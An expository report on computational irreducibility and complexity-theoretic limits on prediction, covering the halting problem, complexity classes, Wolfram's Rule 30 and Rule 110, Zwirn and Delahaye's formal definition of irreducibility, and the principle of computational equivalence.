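# Computational irreducibility and complexity-theoretic limits on prediction

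## What it means for a process to be unpredictable

A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its later states is to run it or do about as much work as running it would take. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much time and memory any method needs to solve a given problem. Both set limits on prediction, and people have applied both to the debate about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human individuals and organisations at most cognitive tasks. Whether there would still be things such a system could not foresee, and whether that would matter, depends on what prevents the prediction. People use the word "unpredictable" for at least four largely unrelated obstacles.

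### Determined but not predictable

In 1820 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. He wrote that, with enough power of analysis, it would find nothing uncertain, past or future. This picture mixes determinism with predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixing everything that happens afterwards. It finds no logical connection between determinism and predictability for finite predictors inside the world. Prediction can also be possible without determinism. Even if every spin of a casino's roulette wheel were pure chance, the owner could forecast the year's takings quite well.

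This report concerns the opposite case, a process that is fully determined but still unpredictable. Computing machines are the clearest examples, because each step follows from the last by a known rule and the starting state can be read in full.

### Two simple machines

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each updated at every step by one fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ such rules. One rule makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, this rule gives two black cells after one step, one on either side of the starting point. After two steps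 there are two black cells, each two places from the start, and after three steps there are four. This automaton has a shortcut, a method that gives the outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process takes. Whenever the number of steps is a power of two, exactly two cells are black, each that many places from the centre, so anyone can write down row 1,024 without computing the 1,023 rows before it.

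The British mathematician Alan Turing described the other machine in the 1930s. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, a finite number of internal states and a finite table of instructions. At each step the head reads the symbol under it, and the table determines which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. If the machine reaches a special halting state, it stops and the tape holds the result, but it may never reach that state.

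A Turing machine is crude, but the Church-Turing thesis holds that it can compute anything that any reasonable mechanical method can. This is a thesis rather than a theorem because "reasonable mechanical method" is an informal idea, but the many rival models that mathematicians have proposed all turned out to compute the same functions. The table of one machine can also be written as data on the tape of another, so a single machine can read the description of any other and imitate it. A machine or process that can do this is called universal. Given the right starting state, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Some cellular automata are universal too, so results about computers can also apply to them.

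### The halting problem

No program can take the text of any program and any input and always determine, in a finite time, whether that program would eventually stop on that input. If such a program, H, existed, we could use it to write a second program, D. D would take the text of a program and use H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D would then loop forever if H's answer was "stops", and stop if H's answer was "runs forever". Given its own text, D would do the opposite of what H predicted, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

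Mathematicians call such a question undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Many individual programs are easy to settle, and anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But no method can confirm in general that a program will run forever, since a program that has not stopped after a billion steps may stop at the next one. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) points out that for every formal system of axioms, there is some Turing machine that never halts although the system cannot prove it.

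### Running time and the worst case

A program that is sure to stop may still take too long to be useful. Complexity theorists count the basic steps a program takes as a function of the size $n$ of its input, roughly the number of symbols needed to write it down. By default they use the worst case, which is the number of steps for the hardest input of a given size. In average-case analysis, they instead consider inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

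Two old methods from arithmetic show how much running times can differ. Euclid's algorithm tests whether two numbers share a factor by taking remainders repeatedly, and it needs at most about five remainders per decimal digit. Trial division looks for a number's factors by trying the smaller numbers one by one, so each extra binary digit doubles the work. For scale, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a 250-digit binary numeral, which fits on a few lines of paper, can stand for a number larger than the age of the universe in Planck times, the smallest unit of time physicists use.

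Euclid's algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Trial division takes exponential time. Since the 1960s theorists have treated polynomial time as the standard of "feasible", partly because the choice of machine hardly affects it. A Turing machine with one tape needs about $n^2$ steps to check whether a word of length $n$ is a palindrome, and a machine with two tapes needs about $n$, but a one-tape machine never needs more than about the square of the time that a machine with more tapes takes. The standard is rough, since it classes a running time of $2^{1000} \cdot n$ as feasible and one of $2^{0.000001n}$ as infeasible, although the second is far shorter on any input likely to arise in practice.

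### Four classes of problem

Theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by the computing resources needed to answer them. The class **P** contains those that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. One example is whether an employer can fill every vacancy with a different person, given a list of which candidates could do which job.

**NP** is the class of questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given the right evidence. One example is whether a delivery route can visit 60 given towns and return home within 2,000 kilometres. A driver who has such a route can prove it by adding up the distances, but finding one is harder. There are up to $n!$ orders in which to visit $n$ towns. A method Richard Bellman published in 1962 cuts the work to about $2^n n^2$ steps, but for 60 towns that is still about $4 \times 10^{21}$ steps, which would take more than 100,000 years at a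 billion steps a second.

**PSPACE** is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One example comes from a game in which players take turns naming a town that begins with the last letter of the previous one, without repeats, and the first player who gets stuck loses. The problem is to decide, given a fixed list of towns, whether the player who starts can force a win. No game lasts longer than the list, so a computer can work through every line of play one after another and reuse the same small amount of memory, although this can take an enormous amount of time.

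**EXPTIME** (or EXP) is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The standard example is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an $n$ by $n$ board. A program can list all the positions, of which there are exponentially many, and work backwards from the checkmates.

Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction is a quick, polynomial-time translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, conference timetabling reduces to SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The reduction uses a statement such as "session A is in slot 1" for each session and slot, and combines these statements into a formula requiring that every session has a slot and that no two sessions with the same speaker share one. The formula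 can be satisfied exactly when a workable timetable exists. A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for timetabling, and in that sense SAT is at least as hard as timetabling.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it is also a member. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that SAT is NP-complete by showing how to write the entire run of a machine that checks evidence as one formula. Researchers have since proved that thousands of other problems, including the delivery round, are NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

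### What is proved and what is believed

Each of the four classes contains the one before it. A machine can try every possible piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same memory, so NP lies inside PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations and would loop forever if it repeated one, so PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME.

Proving that the larger classes contain new problems is harder. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns adapted Turing's halting argument in 1965 to prove that a sufficiently larger time limit always lets machines solve more problems. P and EXPTIME therefore differ, so at least one of the three steps from P up to EXPTIME must add problems, but the theorem does not identify which. An EXPTIME-complete problem thus has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas ruling out such an algorithm for an NP-complete problem depends on the conjecture that P and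 NP differ. Most theorists believe the conjecture, but nobody had published a proof by late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished results and still treated the question as unsolved.

Beliefs of this kind can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, holds that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs time exponential in its number of variables in the worst case. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) claimed to refute it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables. OpenAI also announced a refutation. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) examined OpenAI's claim while independent review was still under way.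 Even a correct refutation would not disprove P ≠ NP, because a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential but faster than every polynomial.

A month later, however, both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It means that no polynomial-sized arrangement of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reported that Anthropic's version had passed three independent proof-checking programs, but that no full review by human mathematicians was yet on record. The result does not settle P versus NP, though it makes the usual belief that P ≠ NP look a little safer.

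### Four obstacles to prediction

Some questions cannot be answered by any algorithm, however much speed and memory are available. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever display a certain error message, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. The question becomes decidable if it is limited to a fixed number of steps, such as the next million, because one can run the program for that many steps and see whether the message appears.

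Far more often, an algorithm exists but is too slow. The delivery round is a finite puzzle with a definite answer, but the work in Bellman's method more than doubles with each added town. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about nine more towns in the same time. Complexity classes describe the worst case, so a particular round may be easy. It is also a conjecture, not a proven result, that NP-complete problems have no fast method.

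A process can also be unpredictable because no method is faster than simulating it. The process may have a short description, but predicting its millionth step takes about a million steps. Zwirn and Delahaye give a case where something close to this is provable: no one can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about $\log^2 n$. Some problems are solvable in $n^2 \log^2 n$ steps but not in $n^2$, and a universal machine can imitate other machines with little loss of speed, so a much faster universal machine would solve those problems in less time than they require. The theorem applies to the universal machine across all the programs it can run, and many individual programs do have shortcuts. For particular simple processes, such as the cellular automaton known as rule 30, irreducibility is a conjecture. Irreducibility also limits the number of steps, not the time they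 take. Zwirn and Delahaye note that a modern computer will finish an old one's program before the old one does, so a forecaster with faster hardware than the process can still have the answer in advance.

Chaotic systems are hard to predict for another reason, which is that their starting state is not known exactly and small errors in it grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the standard bound on how far ahead a forecast can reach as $T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \frac{\delta}{C\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the error in the initial measurement, $\delta$ the largest error the forecaster will tolerate, $\lambda$ the rate at which errors grow and $C$ a constant. Because the bound is logarithmic, even a large improvement in measurement extends the forecast only slightly. One example is a process that repeatedly doubles a number between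 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. An error in the starting number doubles at every step, so a measurement a thousand times finer extends the forecast by only about ten steps. Yet the process has an excellent shortcut for anyone who knows the starting number exactly, since deleting the first million binary digits after the point gives the state after a million steps. In a cellular automaton, by contrast, the starting row is known exactly, so any difficulty lies wholly in the computation.

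## Computational irreducibility and its formal definition

### Wolfram's claim

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Stephen Wolfram (1985) argued that there is no shortcut for predicting the outcome of many natural processes. He treated physical processes as computations and computers as physical systems. Physicists often find a system's outcome without tracing each step, as when an astronomer uses a formula to work out where a planet will be in a hundred years. Wolfram reasoned that this works only if the computations behind the formula are more sophisticated than those the system itself performs. But he expected universal computers to be as powerful as any physical system can be. If so, no device can use a shortcut to predict a system that can act as a universal computer, and the only way to learn what the system will do is to simulate it or watch it.

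Researchers already knew how to build universal computers, in principle, out of electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions and gases of hard spheres with obstacles. Wolfram conceded that these constructions were arcane and that irreducibility would be rare if it occurred only in them. But he argued that it is common, writing that "computational reducibility may well be the exception rather than the rule."

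In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram claimed that behaviour always has a shortcut if it is repetitive or nested (built from smaller copies of itself), and that practically all other behaviour has none. He based this on a broader principle that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations.

Universality does not by itself imply irreducibility. Wolfram (2019) acknowledges in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that knowing a system is universal does not settle what happens from one particular starting state or how long a given result takes to compute. The simplest test is therefore one simple rule run from one simple starting state.

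### Rule 90 and rule 30

Wolfram numbers the 256 simplest cellular automata by reading the eight outputs of each rule as a binary number. Rule 90 is the automaton with a shortcut from the previous section. If black counts as 1 and white as 0, each new cell is the sum of its two neighbours, reduced to 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Pascal's triangle grows by the same kind of addition. So, starting from one black cell, the cell $k$ places from the centre after $n$ steps is

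$$\binom{n}{(n+k)/2} \bmod 2,$$

and cells for which $n+k$ is odd are white.

A cell is black if the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{m}$ is odd and white if it is even. The coefficient can be enormous for large $n$, but a nineteenth-century theorem gives its parity directly. It is odd exactly when, in binary, $n$ has a 1 in every place where $m$ has a 1. The number 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary. For the centre cell at step 1,000, $m$ is 500, or 0111110100, which has a 1 in two places where 1,000 has a 0, so the cell is white. For the cell 984 places from the centre, $m$ is 992, or 1111100000, and 1,000 has a 1 in all the same places, so the cell is black. This method only requires comparing ten digits, whereas running the rule for 1,000 steps would take about a million cell updates.

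In rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's previous colour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. From one black cell, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, and the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. No one knows a formula for this column. If the three cells above are $p$, $q$ and $r$, the new cell is $p+q+r+qr$ modulo 2. Without the product $qr$, this would be rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. In the column next to the centre of rule 150, for example, the cell in row $n$ is black exactly when $n$ ends in an odd number of zeros in binary, counting the starting row as row 1.

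Even rule 30's pattern is reducible in places. The diagonals along its left edge eventually repeat, and those along its right edge have a nested structure. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* uses this nested structure to compute the 121 rightmost non-white diagonals down to row $2^{40}$ (about a trillion), far beyond what anyone could reach by updating every cell. The irreducibility conjecture is about the disordered interior, whose best-known part is the centre column.

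### The Rule 30 prizes

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for the answers to three questions about the centre column:

1. Does it always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the $n$th cell take at least on the order of $n$ computing steps?

The third question is about irreducibility. If the column did start to repeat, anyone who knew the cycle could use it to skip ahead, so a "no" to the first question would also mean a "no" to the third. A column that never repeats can still be easy to compute, as rule 150 shows. Running rule 30 directly takes about $n^2$ cell updates to reach the $n$th cell. Wolfram is confident that some method could improve on that, but he suspects that none can do it in fewer than $n$ operations.

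The evidence so far supports Wolfram. The column does not repeat in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black. All of the roughly four million possible 22-cell blocks appear within the first 59 million cells. He tried many statistical tests for randomness and found no significant deviation, and he failed to train a neural network to predict the column. His company's software used rule 30 for years as its source of random numbers.

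A pattern can hold for a very long time and then change. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stays the same colour for at least a million more. In number theory, a standard estimate of how many primes lie below $n$ is too high for every $n$ anyone has checked, but mathematicians have proved that it is too low for some $n$ below $10^{317}$.

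In 1986 the mathematician Erica Jen proved a partial result, that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Rule 30 either copies or reverses the left neighbour's colour, so anyone who knows a cell, its right neighbour and the cell's next colour can work out the left neighbour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine every column to their left. If both repeated with some period from some row onwards, all the columns to their left would repeat with that period from the same row. This is impossible, because a column far enough to the left stays white for more than a whole period after that row and then turns black when the edge of the pattern reaches it. No one has extended the argument to a single column. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves a weaker statement, that no finite pattern of black cells can keep the centre column white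 for ever. Every row of rule 30 is itself a finite pattern, so the centre column can't turn permanently white at a later row either. Jen's work had already ruled out a column that turns permanently black, so the centre column can never settle on one colour, although it might still settle into a longer cycle.

The answer to the second question is yes for random starts. If a coin toss sets the colour of each starting cell, every later cell is black with probability exactly one half, because flipping the colour of the leftmost starting cell that can affect it always flips its colour too. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) points out that this implies nothing about the column below a single black cell, which is one fixed sequence.

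The third question has seen the least progress. The shortcut for rule 150 needs only a tiny machine that reads the binary digits of $n$ from right to left and tracks whether the number of zeros so far is odd or even. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (September 2026) proves that a machine of this type for rule 30's centre column would need at least 8,191 internal states. The proof compares 8,191 sequences of cells taken from the column at regular intervals and finds that all of them differ, which gives the highest bound that test could produce. It does not rule out a larger machine or a different kind of method. The paper treats all three prize questions as unanswered, and no solution appears to have been published since.

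### Why the obvious definitions fail

Proving that rule 30 is irreducible would also require an exact definition of irreducibility. Wolfram's informal definition is that the only way to reach the $n$th state is to pass through all the earlier ones. Zwirn and Delahaye object that this is too strict, because a method could pass through slightly different states and correct the result at the end. For example, rule 135 is rule 30 with black and white exchanged. Running rule 135 from a single white cell on a black background and swapping the colours in the final row gives the correct row of rule 30 without producing any of the earlier ones. Under the strict definition, this would make rule 30 reducible, although the method saves no work.

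Zwirn and Delahaye then try to define irreducibility by the Kolmogorov complexity of the states. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand repetitions of "01" have low complexity, while a typical random string has a complexity about equal to its own length. This measure cannot separate predictable automata from irreducible ones, because it ignores how long the program runs. "Run rule 30 for $n$ steps" is a complete description of the $n$th row, so the row's complexity never exceeds that of $n$ by more than a constant. Requiring the $n$th row to always be at least as complex as the number $n$ does not exclude predictable automata either. An automaton that adds a black cell at each end of a black bar is predictable, yet it meets this condition because $n$ can be computed from the length of the bar.

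The logical depth of a string, introduced by the physicist Charles Bennett, is roughly the time that its shortest program takes to print it. A random string is shallow because its shortest program just copies it out, whereas a deep string has a short description that takes a long time to expand. Zwirn and Delahaye consider calling an automaton irreducible if the depth of its $n$th row grows at least as fast as $n^2$. This definition fails for any process with yes-or-no states, such as a single column, because a 0 or a 1 is never deep. It also measures the wrong thing, because irreducibility is about whether one program can find the $n$th state quickly for every $n$, while depth depends on each row's own shortest program, and these programs may have nothing in common.

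Another option is to look only at speed. For a single black cell as the start, Zwirn and Delahaye sort the simplest automata by the time needed to produce all the rows up to row $n$ and the time needed to produce row $n$ directly:

| Example rules | What happens | All rows up to $n$ | Row $n$ directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | the cell vanishes or stays put | about $n$ | constant |
| 2, 16 | the cell moves sideways | about $n$ | about $n$ |
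| 90, 158 | a regular pattern spreads | about $n^2$ | about $n$ |
| 30, 110 | an irregular pattern spreads | about $n^2$ | unknown |

(The printed version lists rule 90 in both the third and last rows, but the surrounding text suggests that the last should be rule 30.) One could then call an automaton irreducible if no program finds its $n$th row in fewer than about $n^2$ steps.

Zwirn and Delahaye consider this necessary but not sufficient, because a method might be just as slow as the simulation and still reach the result in a completely different way. For example, mathematicians assumed until the 1990s that finding the $n$th digit of π meant computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a method that doesn't require them, but according to Wolfram it still takes at least about $n$ steps.

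### Approximating machines

Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition specifies how much a method may differ from step-by-step simulation. They start with a Turing machine that, given $n$, writes out states 1 to $n$ in order. Such a machine is an efficient simulator if no other machine of this kind is faster by more than a constant factor. For rule 30, an efficient simulator takes about $n^2$ steps, because the first $n$ rows contain 1, 3, 5 and so on cells, which add up to $n^2$.

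An approximating machine instead writes out a series of intermediate results, $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n$. These need not be the states themselves, but a second machine, the converter, must be able to turn each one into the corresponding state quickly. The original paper required the conversion time to grow more slowly than the average time an efficient simulator spends on one state. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) relaxed this requirement because writing down row $n$ of a spreading automaton already takes about $n$ steps. It limits the conversion time to a constant multiple of $T(n)/n$, where $T(n)$ is the time the fastest possible method takes to find the $n$th state. If the fastest method for rule 30 takes about $n^2$ steps, the converter has about $n$ steps for row $n$. That is enough to swap the colours of a row, so running rule 135 now counts as an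 approximation of running rule 30.

A process is irreducible, on this definition, if every machine that computes all its states works by way of such an approximation. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no machine can then find the $n$th state faster than an efficient simulator, apart from a constant factor. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any machine M that computes the states. Since the process is irreducible, M produces intermediate results that a converter can turn into states.
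2. Build a new machine that runs M but pauses at each intermediate result, converts it, writes down the state and carries on. This machine writes out all the states in order, so it is a simulator.
3. The $n$ conversions together take at most about $n \times T(n)/n = T(n)$ steps. M itself takes at least $T(n)$, so the new machine is slower than M by at most a constant factor. No simulator can beat the efficient one, so M cannot beat it either.

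The theorem thus derives a limit on how fast the result can be computed from the premise that every program computing it passes through something close to the original states. It does not help prove that premise, which would require showing that it holds for all possible programs, including those nobody has thought of.

Zwirn's revision also distinguishes a strong form of irreducibility, which holds for every $n$, from a weaker form, which holds for infinitely many $n$. The weaker form includes a function that equals 1 at every even number and follows an irreducible process at the odd ones. Half of its values are trivial, but it would be strange to call the function predictable. Zwirn also has to assume that a fastest method exists. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest method, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Those problems are artificial,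 and Zwirn excludes them.

### How far any computation can be sped up

These definitions ignore constant factors because almost any computation can be made faster by a constant factor. By the linear speed-up theorem, for any Turing machine that takes $T(n)$ steps and any $\varepsilon > 0$, another machine does the same job in $\varepsilon T(n) + n$ steps. The faster machine packs many tape cells into one symbol and uses a larger table of instructions, so each step does the work of many. The same method works for cellular automata. In rule 30, the colour of a cell two steps from now depends on five cells, so a table with $2^5 = 32$ entries can advance the automaton two steps at once. Advancing it ten steps at once takes a table with $2^{21}$, or about two million, entries. The simulation becomes faster, but its running time still grows as $n^2$.

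Rule 90 allows a much greater gain, one that grows with $n$. A universal machine does not, because of a version of the halting argument with a time limit. Suppose a program D receives the text of another program, $n$ symbols long. D imitates that program running on its own text and, if the program finishes within the time limit, gives the opposite answer. On a machine with several tapes, imitating a program takes longer than running it by a factor of only about $\log n$. Let D's time limit be $n^2$ multiplied by something that grows slightly faster than $\log n$. D can then finish imitating any program that takes about $n^2$ steps, provided the text is long enough, and adding instructions that do nothing can make any program's text long enough. So D disagrees with every such program on at least one input, and none of them can solve the problem D solves, although D takes only slightly longer.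 This is an instance of the time hierarchy theorem.

When a universal machine runs D, imitating D adds another factor of $\log n$, so the run takes slightly more than $n^2 \log^2 n$ steps. If another machine always produced the same answers faster by more than a factor of about $\log^2 n$, it would solve D's problem in fewer than about $n^2$ steps, which is impossible. This explains the limit of about $\log^2 n$ in the previous section. One logarithm comes from the gap in the hierarchy theorem and the other from the imitation. For an input of a million symbols, $\log^2 n$ is about 400, whereas $n^2$ is a trillion.

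This result is unconditional, unlike those that depend on P ≠ NP, but it leaves the case of rule 30 open. It also limits only running time, so another machine might still reach the same answers by a completely different method.

### Proved and unproved cases

Nobody has proved that any familiar process is irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense. Their paper ends with a list of candidates, including the powers of 2 written in decimal, the factorials, the $n$th prime number, rule 30, and rule 110, an automaton known to be universal.

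At least three of these candidates fail. Repeated squaring, with doubling where necessary, gives $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ in about 25 multiplications. With modern methods for multiplying large numbers, these take far fewer steps than writing out all the powers up to that point, which have some 150 billion digits in total. The powers of 2 are therefore not irreducible, by the theorem above. Zwirn himself observed in 2013 that a program can compute powers of 3 without passing through all the earlier ones, and that it can multiply the numbers in a factorial in any order. Multiplying them in pairs, and then multiplying the results in pairs, is much faster than listing every smaller factorial. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century how to count the primes below a given number without finding each one, and modern versions of the method are much faster than listing them.

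In a 2013 paper, Zwirn proposes two new candidates, again without proof. The first is to count how many of the first $n$ strings belong to a given set that a program can recognise. He suggests that, in general, this requires testing all $n$ strings. That cannot hold for every set, since primes can be counted without testing every number. The second is to count how many of the first $n$ starting patterns in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton that John Conway invented in 1970, still have live cells after $n$ steps.

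A decade later, *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) still described the irreducibility of rule 110 and Langton's ant as unproved. The ant is a marker that moves around a grid, turning left or right according to the colour of each square and then changing that colour. On a blank grid it wanders apparently at random for about 10,000 steps, then repeats a 104-step sequence that moves it away in a straight line. Once the repetition starts, the ant's later positions can be calculated without simulating every step, so the ant could be irreducible only on other starting grids.

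Failed attempts to find a shortcut are weak evidence of irreducibility, because mathematicians have few ways to prove that a problem needs many steps. According to Wolfram, almost all known lower bounds for explicit problems are the time it takes to read the input. For the millionth cell in the centre column of rule 30, reading the input takes about 20 steps, one for each binary digit of a million, while the direct method takes about a trillion cell updates.

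## The principle of computational equivalence

Wolfram's claim that almost every complicated process lacks a shortcut rests on what he calls the principle of computational equivalence. He writes that almost all processes "that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication."

### From equivalence to irreducibility

Wolfram holds that there is one highest level of computational sophistication, and that universal systems and almost all complicated processes reach it. On Wolfram Science, the website of *A New Kind of Science*, he extends this claim to processes with very simple rules and starting states.

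Wolfram derives irreducibility from this principle much as he did in 1985. A predictor cannot exceed the highest level of computational sophistication either, so it is no more sophisticated than the system and has no general way to compute the system's behavior faster than the system itself does.

The parts of this argument are not equally strong. A cellular automaton is a computation by definition, and treating nature as one is a common working assumption. The claim that sophistication has an upper limit is close to the Church-Turing thesis, which few researchers doubt. Joosten (2012) notes in *On the necessity of complexity* that Wolfram's principle implies that thesis. The claim that almost everything complicated reaches the limit goes much further, and no one has proved it.

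Equal sophistication does not generally imply irreducibility. Two systems are equally sophisticated, in Wolfram's sense, if they can carry out the same computations, but irreducibility also depends on speed. Suppose a modified universal machine counts to $2^k$ before taking the $k$th step of its original computation. It can still compute everything the original machine could, but it needs more than $10^{30}$ steps to do what the original does in 100. The modified machine is universal, yet running the original is a shortcut to its results. The theorem that universal machines cannot be sped up by much applies only to machines that already simulate others efficiently.

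### How rule 110 computes

Wolfram's best evidence that simple rules can reach the highest level is rule 110. In this automaton a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and every other cell keeps its colour. John von Neumann's universal automaton of the 1940s used a two-dimensional grid and 29 states per cell. *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110* (2016) lists the simpler universal automata that followed, ending with Matthew Cook's 1998 result that rule 110 is universal. Cook proved this while working for Wolfram and published the proof in 2004 as *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

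Cook's proof shows that rule 110 can imitate a cyclic tag system, a very simple kind of computer. The system has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words, which it uses in rotation. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string. If that symbol was a 1, it adds the current word to the end of the string. It then moves on to the next word, whether or not it added one. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) gives an example with the words 101, 110 and 10 and the string 11. The first three steps each delete a 1 and add a word, giving 1101, then 101110, then 0111010. The fourth deletes a 0 and leaves 111010. With a suitable list of words, such a system can imitate any Turing machine.

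Rule 110 tends to fill its row with a repeating background pattern, through which small structures known as gliders travel at fixed speeds until they collide. Cook uses the gliders as signals. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives a recipe for turning any Turing machine into a starting row with three parts:

- In the middle, groups of gliders stand for the symbols of the string, and the spacing within a group distinguishes a 1 from a 0.
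- From the right comes an endless repeating train of gliders that carries the list of words. The front of each word hits the first symbol of the string and destroys it. If the symbol was a 1, the word passes through to the far end of the string, and if it was a 0, the collision wipes the word out.
- From the left comes another endless train, whose gliders hit the words that got through and fix them in place as new symbols.

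Cook calculates the exact gaps in the left-hand train from the number of words and 1s in the program, because a glider that arrived too early would hit the string itself. With the correct spacing, the block 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the Turing machine halts. Richard (2008) later gave a second proof, which treats the gliders as abstract particles and avoids much of Cook's case-by-case checking.

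The proof shows that a universal system does not need an elaborate, purpose-built rule; a table with eight entries is enough. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a harsh critic of the book, accepts that this result was new and impressive. But in *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity*, he points out that a great many things are universal, including an idealised pinball machine that Cristopher Moore devised in 1990. He denies that universality makes rule 110 as complex as anything in the universe. Shalizi acknowledges that he is not neutral, because lawyers for Wolfram's company had threatened to sue him and his co-authors for citing Cook's proof.

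### Prepared and typical starting states

Cook's starting row is infinite, with a different repeating pattern on each side. According to the Esolang wiki page *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether rule 110 is universal when it starts from a finite pattern. If coin tosses set the colour of every cell, the probability of getting both infinite repeating patterns is zero. A finite piece of the row, $L$ cells long, would appear somewhere, but the chance of finding it at any given position is $2^{-L}$. Disturbances from the random cells around it could also reach its centre after about $L/2$ steps.

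A universal rule need not do anything sophisticated from an ordinary initial condition. Joosten suggests reading "universal" as "potentially complex", since a system that can imitate every process can also imitate simple ones. Rule 110, for example, is universal, but from a single black cell it produces gliders that interact in complicated ways for only about 2,800 steps, after which the collisions end and the pattern becomes regular. Wolfram concedes that his principle would not follow even if a wide range of systems turned out to be universal.

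Scott Aaronson found a similar gap when he reviewed the book in 2002. Wolfram had suspected that even very simple automata would give rise to NP-complete problems about which starting states lead to a given result. *Book Review* considers a version for rule 110 on a row of $n$ cells, where the task is to decide whether some starting row leads to a given final row in exactly $t$ steps and meets a condition that is quick to check. Aaronson proved that, for any $t$ that grows polynomially with $n$, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve all but a small fraction of cases. Each of the $2^n$ starting rows leads to exactly one final row, so a final row has one possible start on average. Most have few enough that the algorithm can work backwards and check them all. Any hard cases would be among the rare final rows constructed to encode a puzzle.

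### Equal power and unequal speed

Aaronson also objected that the known proof did not address the simulation's speed. Cook's construction turns a Turing machine into a tag system, an older relative of the cyclic tag system, and then into gliders. The method available in 2002 for the first conversion dates from work by John Cocke and Marvin Minsky in 1964, and it made the simulation exponentially slower than the original machine. A tag system cannot easily keep track of which symbols are next to each other, so their method represents a number $n$ as $n$ copies of one symbol. A Turing machine tape with 100 binary digits can then need about $10^{30}$ symbols, and the tag system has to process them all to simulate one step.

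Running the Turing machine instead gives the same answer, so the universal tag system has an exponential shortcut from these starting states. The Turing machine is no more sophisticated than the tag system. The machine that counts between steps was built to make this point, but this example came out of an ordinary proof of universality.

In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods overcame the problem for rule 110 by finding a more complicated way for a cyclic tag system to imitate a Turing machine in only polynomial time. Aaronson's objection no longer applies to rule 110, but his general point still holds, because a proof of universality alone puts no limit on the slowdown. Even a polynomial slowdown can be severe. If imitation squares the running time, a calculation of a billion steps takes $10^{18}$ steps.

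The computation used to prepare the starting state must also be limited. Otherwise, whoever prepares it could solve the problem beforehand and write the answer into the starting row, and even an automaton whose cells never change colour would seem to compute. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, require a limit on the time spent encoding the input and decoding the output. They checked every stage of the rule 110 construction and proved that the encoding, the decoding and the imitation itself all take polynomial time.

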